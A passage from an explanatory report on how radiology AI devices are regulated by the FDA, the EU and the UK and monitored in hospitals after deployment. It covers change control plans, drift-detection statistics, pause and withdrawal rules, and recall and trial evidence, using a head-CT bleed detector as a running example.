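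Congress has ordered the FDA to identify any changes in the law that it would need to oversee AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA had already asked the public in September 2025 how best to measure these devices' performance in real use.

### Predetermined change control plans

An FDA decision covers the version the agency reviewed, and a maker that changes a device significantly generally has to apply again. A maker can avoid some of those applications with a predetermined change control plan, which describes what it will change and how it will test each change. The FDA authorises the plan along with the device. Congress put these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

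For the bleed detector, a plan might allow the following retraining:

1. Once a year, the maker adds newly labelled head CTs, including many with thin subdural bleeds, and retrains the same design. The intended patients, the type of scan and the alert stay the same.
2. The maker runs the old and new versions on 400 scans with bleeding and 2,000 without, all from hospitals that supply no training data.
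3. It releases the new version only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 85% for sensitivity and above 90% for specificity. The new version must also find at least as many bleeds of each type as the old one.
4. It tells hospitals what has changed and updates the product's labelling.

Suppose the old version finds 360 of the 400 bleeds, and the new one finds 372 and gives 120 false alerts. The new version's sensitivity is 93% (90% to 95%) and its specificity is 94% (93% to 95%), so it meets both minimums. But if it finds 16 more subdural bleeds than the old version and 4 fewer bleeds within the brain tissue, it fails the last condition and the maker can't release it under the plan. The plan wouldn't cover a version that also detected skull fractures, or one meant for children.

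A maker could undermine this plan by retraining ten times and releasing the first version that passed, so the plan should limit the number of attempts or require new test cases for each one. The plan also wouldn't detect changes in radiologists' behavior, such as greater trust in a model that raises fewer false alerts.

### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes imaging software, asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review: software that triages cases, detects abnormalities, assesses them, or both detects and assesses them. A maker would qualify if it already had one clearance. As Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a triage clearance would count only towards other triage products, while a clearance for any of the other three types would count towards all three.

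Under this proposal, a company with a cleared bleed detector could have begun selling triage software for clots in the lungs without first submitting its test results to the FDA. In exchange, it would have had to monitor the product after sale, let users export the results and sell only to sites with a training programme. The existing special controls and quality rules would still have applied.

Harrison.ai argued that American patients lack tools available elsewhere. Its post *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, and that the country may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. In its petition, Harrison.ai also argued that makers often seek US clearance for only a few of the findings their software can detect. The company has nine clearances covering 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CTs, and it believes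 that software checking for more than 100 findings at once would catch disease earlier.

The difference in available products seems real, but it doesn't necessarily make patients worse off. In the LungIMPACT trial, faster chest X-ray reports did not significantly speed up lung cancer diagnosis.

RSNA opposed the petition, arguing that success with one product doesn't guarantee success with another, since a model for mammograms and a model for lung nodules deal with different patients, images and artefacts. It also considered monitoring after sale too underdeveloped to replace a review before sale. It preferred stronger, mandatory change control plans, with both hospitals and makers reporting problems directly to the FDA.

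The American College of Radiology focused on the conditions it would want if the FDA granted the exemption, asking for public model cards and compulsory participation in an independent national registry. Its members feared that hospitals would have to check the products themselves without being paid for it, and that small practices couldn't do it. Exempt products would also have no public 510(k) summary.

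The law treats such a petition as granted if the FDA doesn't answer within 180 days. The agency refused it on 1 April 2026, with less than three weeks to spare. Carey describes the 16-page response in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Its main reasons were these:

- An earlier clearance doesn't show that a maker can develop a different product well. The right data, reference standard and clinical expertise vary from one use to another.
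- Detection software and diagnosis software need different tests, so a clearance for one shouldn't count towards the other.
- Makers would have judged for themselves whether their monitoring plans matched the risks, and the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans.
- Users can't reliably notice errors before they cause harm. A doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether an alert on a mammogram is true or false.

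The last reason matters because, before exempting a device, the FDA considers whether users would readily detect dangerous changes in time or whether the changes would add little risk. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency also argued it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

According to the response, over several years the FDA put every 510(k) submission under one product code on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of those makers already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA took this as a sign that experienced makers still submit inadequate evidence. Harrison.ai replied that if every submission fails at first, the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence.

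The statistic can't settle the dispute without more detail about what happened after the holds. If makers withdrew or improved their products, the reviews probably protected patients. If they mostly supplied extra paperwork for unchanged products, Harrison.ai's argument has some merit. The FDA can still clear a device after a hold, and Carey reports that it cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025.

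The FDA suggested change control plans as an alternative. Harrison.ai replied that these plans don't solve its main problem, which is the evidence required for software that detects many findings. It wants the FDA to accept standalone tests in place of reader studies, and to accept more data from abroad. The American College of Radiology was also open to standalone tests if the users were qualified to read the images unaided. But when the experienced British mammogram readers used AI, they overlooked more of the cancers it had missed than they did without it. A standalone test would not have revealed this because it measures the software without a reader.

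The refusal looks right on the available evidence, because the proposed monitoring depended on hospitals, and many hospitals see too few cases to detect a moderate loss of sensitivity. But several products that passed FDA review did worse in hospitals than in their clearance data, which is a good argument for requiring both review and monitoring.

### Foundation models and software that drafts reports

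In September 2026, the FDA cleared chest X-ray software from DeepHealth that helps doctors find and locate abnormalities such as lung nodules and pneumothorax. Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that the company describes it as one of the first cleared chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model. Its output is still conventional, so testers can measure its sensitivity and specificity for each finding, as they would for an older network.

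Generative software that drafts a whole report is harder to assess, because a draft can contain an error about almost anything. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device.

Some makers of report-drafting software have a breakthrough designation, including Aidoc and, since late November 2026, Harrison.ai. The FDA gives this status to promising devices for serious conditions, and it brings closer contact with reviewers and faster review. The maker still needs authorisation to market the device for clinical use. The company announcement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) states that Harrison.ai's drafting software is for investigational use only. It adds that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation, though some of the others are presumably still in development.

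The announcement also reports a pilot study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In separate internal tests on 14 findings, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how often a radiologist would approve a draft with a serious mistake.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), which supports the idea. For example, software that sends out a head-CT report by itself acts more independently than software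 whose drafts a radiologist checks, but a false "no haemorrhage" could be dangerous in either case.

The paper also raises a "competency-based" approach. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. None of this is binding yet, and the FDA plans to write draft guidance on generative AI during fiscal 2027.

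### The EU and the UK

Imaging software sold in the EU needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For most of this software, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product first. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that needing this assessment also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The maker will then have further duties on data quality, risk management, human oversight, record-keeping, accuracy, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale.

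The EU has postponed those high-risk duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, took effect three days later. The Medical Device Regulation still applies to imaging software in the meantime.

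The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted lawmakers to put the AI requirements into device law so that makers would follow one set of rules, but the lawmakers didn't do so. The new regulation does let the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law gives equivalent protection. Until the Commission uses that power, makers will have to plan for both the AI Act and device law.

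The question is still open because the European Commission published a separate bill, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), on 16 December 2025. The bill would move device law from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so that device law would become the main framework and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026) examine this change in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*. If lawmakers pass the bill before August 2028, the postponed duties may never apply to imaging software in their present form.

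In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices under rules from 2002, which the government plans to amend. The government may recognise CE-marked devices in Great Britain indefinitely. If it does, changes to EU device law could also affect products on the British market, according to a UK government memorandum. The MHRA is also working on rules better suited to generative AI, which its officials discussed with their American counterparts in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

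## Accepting and monitoring a model at a hospital

FDA clearance lets the maker sell the bleed detector. The hospital that buys it still has to check whether it works on local scanners and patients, and notice if it stops working. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?*, a review of how radiology departments adopt AI, proposes a test on stored local scans, then a limited trial, full use and continued monitoring.

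The table applies similar steps to the example hospital. The division of work partly follows the practice parameter for imaging AI that the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved in May 2026. A practice parameter is professional guidance and isn't legally binding.

| Step | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Local test | The product reads the hospital's own recent scans | A radiologist sets the pass mark and oversees labelling, and a data scientist analyses the results |
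| Silent mode | The product reads live scans, but nobody sees its alerts | IT staff run it, and a named radiologist follows up possible missed bleeds |
| Go-live decision | The hospital approves one version for one use | The AI governance group |
| Monitoring | Staff track the scans, the alerts and the missed bleeds | A data scientist or medical physicist makes the charts, and a radiologist interprets them |
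| Pause | The hospital hides the alerts again | The lead radiologist, or a deputy at night |
| Withdrawal | The hospital stops using the product | The AI governance group |

In a small hospital, one person may fill several roles. ACR wants at least one imaging doctor in the governance group and expects members who requested a product to stay out of the decision on it.

### From local test to go-live

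The example hospital performs 700 head CTs a week, about 14 of them with bleeding, so it needs roughly 14 weeks of past scans to collect 200 that show bleeding. Its radiologists can label those 200 and a random sample of 1,000 other scans, as described earlier. In its guidance, the ACR asks practices to agree on the pass mark before the test and to include scans from different scanner makes and protocols, with different levels of image quality.

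Four weeks in silent mode would add only about 56 bleeds, too few to measure sensitivity well. But the hospital would learn how many alerts to expect in a normal week, which it needs to know for monitoring later.

The hospital should also rerun a few benchmark scans after any change to its computers. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* that different versions of a common programming library processed images differently and gave inconsistent results, so they now ship each model with ten benchmark examinations.

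If the product passes, the governance group should put the limits of its approval in writing:

> Radiologists may use version 3.1, at the threshold we tested, to decide which adult head CT without contrast dye to open next. They must still read every scan. This approval covers scanners A and B. It does not cover children, patients who have had brain surgery, or any later version. It ends after 12 months unless the governance group renews it.

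### Monitoring inputs

Input monitoring checks for changes in the scans. The easiest checks use information stored with each image, such as slice thickness, scanner model and the patient's age. If a technician changes the standard slice thickness from 1 to 5 millimetres, a simple rule can detect the change on the first scan.

Changes in the picture itself, such as more noise, need a statistical test. Software typically uses a network to reduce each scan to a list of numbers, then compares recent lists with those from the validation period. A common test is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

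MMD² = average similarity among old scans + average similarity among new scans − 2 × average similarity between old and new scans

If nothing has changed, the result is close to zero. To estimate how large it could be by chance, the software mixes the old and new scans, splits them at random and recalculates, often hundreds of times. It raises an alarm if the original value is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

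Another method is to train a classifier to tell old scans from new ones, just as testers train one to tell scanners apart. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes experiments in which such classifiers consistently outperformed the other tests.

### Monitoring outputs

Output monitoring tracks the model's scores or alerts. At 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the example hospital should get 12.6 true alerts and 34.3 false ones in an average week, about 47 in total. The standard deviation of the weekly count is √(700 × 0.067 × 0.933), or 6.6. A three-sigma chart raises an alarm when the count is at least three standard deviations from the average, which here means about 27 alerts or fewer, or about 67 or more.

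The chart is good at detecting a rise in false alerts. If specificity falls to 90%, the expected count rises to 81, and the chance of an alarm in the first week is about 96%.

An alarm based on the weekly count is nearly useless for detecting a rise in missed bleeds. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the expected count drops only from 47 to 44. The chance of an alarm in any week is then roughly 1 in 300, about the same as when nothing is wrong, so the hospital could wait more than five years for one.

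A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is better at detecting small changes that persist, because it carries evidence over from week to week. To look for a fall in alerts, the hospital updates a running total S each week:

new S = the larger of 0 and [old S + (expected alerts − observed alerts) / 6.6 − 0.5]

With an alarm at S = 5, a common setting, this chart would take about a year on average to detect the fall from 47 to 44. Even then, the hospital wouldn't know the cause, because a rise in specificity from 95% to 95.4% would remove as many alerts. Plotting the scores themselves would barely help, since the change affects about 3 scans in 700.

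*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applied both kinds of chart to daily averages of how unusual the images looked, to detect a rise in CT slices taken in the wrong plane or in images that weren't chest X-rays.

Hospital groups should chart each site separately. Suppose ten hospitals like this one pool their alerts and specificity falls to 90% at one of them. The weekly total rises from 469 to 503, which is still well below the pooled limit of 532. That hospital's own chart would almost certainly trigger an alarm. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a system with a separate monitor for each hospital and a combined view of the results.

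### Monitoring accuracy

To detect a fall in sensitivity, the hospital has to count missed bleeds. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats monitoring as a hypothesis test, which makes it possible to work out how many patients the hospital needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs this many confirmed bleeds:

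n = [1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 24

Collecting 24 bleeds takes about two weeks if radiologists check every scan for bleeding, but 17 weeks if they check a random one in ten.

A workable rule is to raise an alarm if the model misses six or more of 24 bleeds. A model with 70% sensitivity would trigger the alarm 77% of the time, and one with 90% sensitivity would trigger it 2.8% of the time. If sensitivity stayed at 90%, a hospital that repeated the test on every new set of 24 bleeds would get a false alarm about once every 14 months.

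CUSUM works here too. Each missed bleed adds ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, to the total, and each detected bleed subtracts 0.25, with the total never going below zero. The hospital doesn't have to wait for a full set of 24, so a run of misses can trigger an alarm within days.

| Monitoring | Change | Typical time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, stored scan data | Thicker slices | The same day |
| Outputs, three-sigma chart | Specificity falls from 95% to 90% | 1 week |
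| Outputs, three-sigma chart | Sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% | More than 5 years |
| Outputs, CUSUM chart | Sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% | About 1 year |
| Accuracy, every scan checked | Sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% | 2 weeks |
| Accuracy, one scan in ten checked | Sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% | 17 weeks |

### Experiments on real images

The largest of these experiments on a natural change used the arrival of COVID-19. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) ran a model for 14 chest findings on 239,235 X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. The model's average AUC barely changed during the first wave. An MMD test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the shift in the data, but only after a delay.

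The team then simulated changes by adding more patients of one kind. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. With 4,000 images, the test also detected a 40% increase in men, which it never did with 500. If the same held for head CTs, the example hospital would need nearly six weeks of scans for one such test.

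Kore and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as accuracy, and treat an alarm as a reason to measure accuracy again. The alarm may have been warranted even though the AUC had held up, because that AUC was an average over 14 findings. In the artificial tests, the scores for single findings were more sensitive to change than the averages.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitoring alarm means a model has become worse. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation, and fed them to two public models. A monitor of the models' internal features raised an alarm for 97% of the altered sets, and a monitor of their outputs did so for 52%.

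In six further tests, the team changed the model's internal features without changing its outputs beyond rounding error. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, and the output monitor in none. A hospital that paused its model at every feature alarm would therefore sometimes pause it when its outputs had not changed.

A shift in the average predicted probability best predicted a worse Brier score, while one of the feature measures best predicted a lower AUC. All the alterations were artificial, and neither model reached the team's minimum AUC of 0.75, so the percentages may not apply to products in use.

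*CheXstray* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers combined several kinds of data about chest X-rays into one drift score that doesn't require diagnoses. When they simulated drift, the score agreed with measured performance. A hospital could use such a score to decide when to check more scans, but the researchers chose the changes it had to detect.

### Why radiologists' reports become unreliable labels

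Radiologists already report every head CT, so their reports provide diagnoses to compare with the model's output. These diagnoses are fairly independent of the model in silent mode, but visible alerts change which bleeds radiologists find.

In the earlier example, radiologists working without the model found 171 of the 180 bleeds that it would flag and 14 of the 20 that it would miss. Measured against their reports, the model's sensitivity is 171/185, or 92%. With the alerts on, they found 177 of the flagged bleeds and 8 of the missed ones, so the measured sensitivity rises to 177/185, or 96%, although the true sensitivity is 90% in both cases.

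If true sensitivity then falls to 70%, and radiologists still find 40% of the unflagged bleeds, the sensitivity measured from their reports will fall from 96% to 85%. Detecting that takes about 44 reported bleeds, or four weeks. But if radiologists have come to rely on the model and find only 10% of the unflagged bleeds, measured sensitivity will fall only from 99% to 96%, which takes roughly 15 weeks to detect. If they found none, measured sensitivity would be 100% however many bleeds the model missed.

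A better check is to have a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the alerts or the first report. Later diagnoses help too, such as a bleed found in surgery or when a patient returns to hospital, but they delay the check and miss small bleeds that heal unnoticed. Patients with a reported bleed are also more likely to have another scan, so later diagnoses still over-represent bleeds that somebody saw the first time.

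Software that extracts labels from reports has the same weakness. ACR's Assess-AI registry compares products' outputs with labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. According to ACR (2026), the registry covers haemorrhage detectors, lets sites compare their results with national figures, and provides a tool for investigating disagreements. It can show that a hospital's results differ from those of other hospitals, but it will tend to miss bleeds that both the product and the radiologist overlooked.

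### PACS-AI at six hospitals

PACS-AI is a free, open-source system that fetches scans from a hospital's image archive, runs models on the hospital's own computers, shows doctors the results and records their feedback. Kadoury and colleagues, who built it, report that six Canadian institutions have installed it. Four of them mainly use it on past scans. Most of the figures come from one institution, the Montreal Heart Institute.

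Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, three models there processed 413 X-ray video studies of the heart's arteries. The system started 607 jobs and completed 515 of them. All 92 others failed because the study didn't contain the type of images the model needed. A test set that experts had already sorted would probably not have included those studies.

Over 13 weeks, doctors rated 638 results from the models installed there, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for missing an important finding, 33 for a disputed measurement and 19 for using the wrong images or the wrong side of the body. These ratings don't measure accuracy, because they cover only 14.9% of the results, and doctors looked more often at cases that the model had flagged or that they disagreed with.

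The team also audited its whole library of models. One model's information sheet listed the wrong type of scan, and several other models lacked files they needed to run. PACS-AI keeps such models from doctors until someone fixes the faults and the models pass a silent run.

Kadoury and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the infrastructure for running and monitoring models, and rarely the models' performance. Their data partly contradict this. A model that looks for weakness in the right side of the heart had an AUC of 0.55, little better than guessing, in patients whose heart attack came from the right coronary artery. Kadoury and colleagues don't report whether patients did better when the models were used.

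### What monitoring costs

A second reading of all 700 scans would take about 100 hours a week, the work of more than two full-time radiologists. This assumes 8 minutes 38 seconds per scan, the teleradiology practice's average for an unflagged healthy scan. Rereading one in ten would take 10 hours. A quick look for blood alone would take less time but might miss the thin bleeds that matter most here.

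Rereading fewer scans puts more patients at risk because a drop in the model's sensitivity takes longer to detect. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the model misses 2.8 more bleeds a week. By the time an alarm is likely, about 5 more patients with bleeding will have stayed in the normal queue if radiologists reread every scan, and about 48 more if they reread one in ten. A sensible compromise is to reread many scans in the first months and after each update, and fewer at other times.

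Each PACS-AI site also needed its own connection to the hospital network and graphics processors with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. In Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026), the software executive Lior Eshel says that every added tool brings another licence, integration and stream of alerts. Eshel sells a product that combines such tools, but monitoring alerts do increase with the number of tools. A hospital with 20 three-sigma charts would get a false alarm about every four months even if every product worked perfectly.

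### Rules for pausing and withdrawing a model

ACR's guidance tells practices to decide in advance who can take a product offline. It also suggests stop rules for particular problems, such as a marked drop in performance in children. The numbers are up to each practice. For the bleed detector, the rules could be these:

| What happens | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark scan gets a different score, or an unapproved version appears | Hide the alerts the same day | IT lead |
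| Weekly alerts reach 27 or 67 | Keep the alerts on, check that scans are arriving, and review 50 flagged scans within two days | Data scientist and lead radiologist |
| The model misses 6 or more of 24 confirmed bleeds | Return to silent mode and look for the cause | Lead radiologist |
| The software may have contributed to serious harm | Hide the alerts, keep the records, and decide whether to report it to the regulator | Lead radiologist or deputy |
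| Nobody fixes the fault within three months | Withdraw the product | AI governance group |

Keeping the detector running after its performance drops can be safer than pausing it. At 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it still moves about 10 patients with bleeding up the queue each week. If one miss is as bad as 19 false alerts, the earlier formula gives a net benefit of 0.011, which is lower than the original 0.015 but better than having no alerts.

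Pausing the model is the better default, provided staff have practised working without it. The net-benefit formula leaves out how radiologists behave. If they look less carefully at unflagged scans, a model that misses 30% of bleeds could do more harm than having no model. The hospital also doesn't yet know why sensitivity has fallen, or whether it will fall further. During the pause, the team can run the model in silent mode to test a repair on current scans.

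### The ACR accreditation programme

On 1 December 2026, ACR launched what it calls the world's first accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. The programme will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027 (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). It assesses the facility's governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. It covers FDA-regulated products and some AI that the FDA doesn't regulate as a medical device.

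The programme builds on the practice parameter, which ACR wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Besides the governance group and local tests, the practice parameter recommends that facilities list every product and version in use, retrain staff after each new version, and record when doctors override a result. Facilities should also report regularly on accuracy, calibration, drift and results for patient subgroups.

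ACR already runs a scheme called ARCH-AI. It recognises organisations that attest to having the right arrangements in place, according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined. ACR plans to retire the scheme once accreditation is established, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*.

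An independent assessment should be harder to pass than a facility's own declaration, but that depends largely on whether the assessors look at results. A hospital could have a governance group, a complete inventory and monthly charts of its alerts, and still not notice for years that its bleed detector had started to miss three bleeds in ten. Assessors could find this weakness in monitoring by asking how many confirmed bleeds the hospital had checked in the past month, and who had read those scans without seeing the alerts.

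## What recalls and evidence reviews show about harm

Nobody has measured directly whether well-tested devices harm fewer patients. Researchers have mostly used recalls as a stand-in, because the FDA publishes them. In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the rules the FDA enforces. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves, and a product can stay in use if an update or repair corrects the fault.

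### Recall rates with and without a reported study

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. They found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Of those events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices. Devices with no clinical validation reported in the FDA's public summary had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

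*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled.

| Clinical study in the FDA documents | Devices | Devices recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Recalls were three times as common without a study as with one. The corresponding odds ratio is 3.2, close to the figure from Lee and colleagues.

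The difference shrank when Ren and colleagues modelled the time to recall and adjusted for more than 30 other variables. Devices with missing information had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had a study, which means they were recalled at a 39% higher rate. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could be 16% lower or three and a half times as high. They still list missing information as a risk factor because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. For a 95% interval to exclude 1, that probability would need to be about 97.5%.

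The 1.39 also applies to devices whose documents don't show whether a study took place. For a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware, the paper's estimated risk of recall within a year is 4.9% if there was no study (1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% if there was one (1.2% to 12.7%), a ratio of about 1.3.

This weak result isn't good evidence that studies make no difference. With only 43 recalls and so many variables, a real effect could easily be missed, and the statistical method pulls uncertain effects towards zero. The model also adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after sale. If poor testing leads to faults, and faults lead to complaints and then a recall, adjusting for the complaints removes part of the effect of poor testing. Some of those reports were European safety notices, in which makers announce corrective action, so they are close to being recalls.

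### Why the recall counts differ

The 182 recall events and the 43 devices are not directly comparable. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single device can contribute many events. The fair comparison is between 60 devices and 43.

Ren and colleagues took their recall data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) and ended follow-up on 31 August 2024. Lee and colleagues included 47 more devices and searched for recalls in late November. Those differences look too small to explain all 17 extra recalled devices, so the teams probably also matched recalls to devices differently.

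In a third study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found 113 recalls affecting 40 of 691 devices. The share of devices with a recall was fairly similar across the three studies, ranging from 4.8% to 6.3%.

### What a recall measures

A fault leads to a recall only if somebody notices it and the maker acts. Suppose two bleed detectors both drop to 70% sensitivity on a new scanner. One maker tests its product every quarter, finds the problem and recalls the software. The other never checks, so its product has no recall on its record and goes on missing three bleeds in ten. Lee and colleagues also point out that they could not count software updates that makers didn't label as recalls.

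Many recalls have nothing to do with a model's diagnosis. Lin and colleagues give the reasons for each of the 40 recalled devices, including lubricating grease that caused marks on head scans, a faulty locking mechanism, scanner noise loud enough to damage hearing, and software that could bring up another patient's scan. One device was recalled because its software had low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment.

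*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the recorded causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. Software was the recorded cause of 46%, compared with 9% of recalls of 510(k) devices in general. Another 23% were still under investigation. A software cause could be a fault in the trained model or an ordinary bug in the program that displays the images.

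### Device type and company type

The FDA's list of AI devices includes whole scanners. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 399 of 1,614 entries as ultrasound, CT, MRI, nuclear medicine or X-ray systems. The AI in these systems typically reduces noise or positions the patient rather than producing a separate diagnosis. A scanner also has motors, locks and cables that can fail, and its maker may not need a clinical study to show that the images are sharp.

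In the data from Ren and colleagues, makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of products that were software alone. Device type could therefore produce much of the apparent benefit of validation. Suppose that clinical studies had no effect on recalls, and that hardware was part of 45% of the devices without a study and 15% of those with one. The expected recall rates would be:

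- without a study: 0.45 × 12.1% + 0.55 × 2.1% = 6.6%
- with a study: 0.15 × 12.1% + 0.85 × 2.1% = 3.6%

Recalls would be nearly twice as common among devices without a study, even though the studies had prevented none. To explain the whole threefold difference this way, the shares would have to be about 57% and 5%, which seems too extreme. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware. Ren and colleagues did, and hardware had the largest hazard ratio in their model, 4.45. The bleed detector is software alone, and only 14 of the 43 recalled devices were software alone, too few to compare reliably by type of evidence.

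The figures on company type are similarly hard to interpret. In the data from Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to rushed launches. Publicly traded companies may also sell more scanners, have more customers and employ more people to investigate complaints. If a fault appears once in 100,000 scans, a product that reads a million scans a year will show it about ten times a year, while one that reads 10,000 will show it about once a decade. Neither study adjusted for how much hospitals used each device.

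A reported study may also be poor. Windecker and colleagues found that the FDA documents gave no design for 259 of the 505 studies. Another 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised trials. Only 29% gave results by sex and 23% by age. Lin and colleagues found sample sizes ranging from 5 to 374,160 people. Both recall studies therefore compare devices that have some public evidence with devices that have none. They don't test whether external validation, calibration or a search for shortcuts makes a recall less likely. A buyer has some reason to prefer a product with a published study, but the recall data don't show that the study prevented harm.

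### The census of trials

Trials that follow patients would be better evidence than recalls. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial and found that three had been tested on patient outcomes. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices and three trials.

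The main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of the 34 trials, workflow in three, and an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life, in the other three. Twenty-five trials enrolled no more than 500 people. At that size, a trial of a bleed detector would include far too few bleeds to detect a ten-point gap in sensitivity between patient groups. Nine trials reported any subgroup analysis, most often by sex (five trials) or age (four), and three covered race or ethnicity.

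The census probably misses relevant trials because of how the team searched. The team collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's pages about each device and ran an automated search for publications that mentioned both the device and a patient outcome. If a university or health service starts a trial after clearance, the trial's number may never appear on the FDA's page. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, which is expected from a search that starts with manufacturers' submissions.

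MASAI seems to be one of the trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues' census missed. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives the trial's US registry number, and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists Transpara 1.7.0, the version MASAI used. Yet the census includes no trial held in a single country outside the US, and MASAI took place entirely in Sweden. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an early MASAI paper in their introduction.

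Three devices is therefore a minimum. But even if the search missed nine in ten devices with a trial of this kind, the true number would be 30, or 2.2% of the total. A device without a trial isn't necessarily harmful, and some devices, such as software that removes noise from an image, may not need one. For most of the rest, nobody outside the company can say whether patients do better or worse.

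### What adverse-event reports reveal about a missed finding

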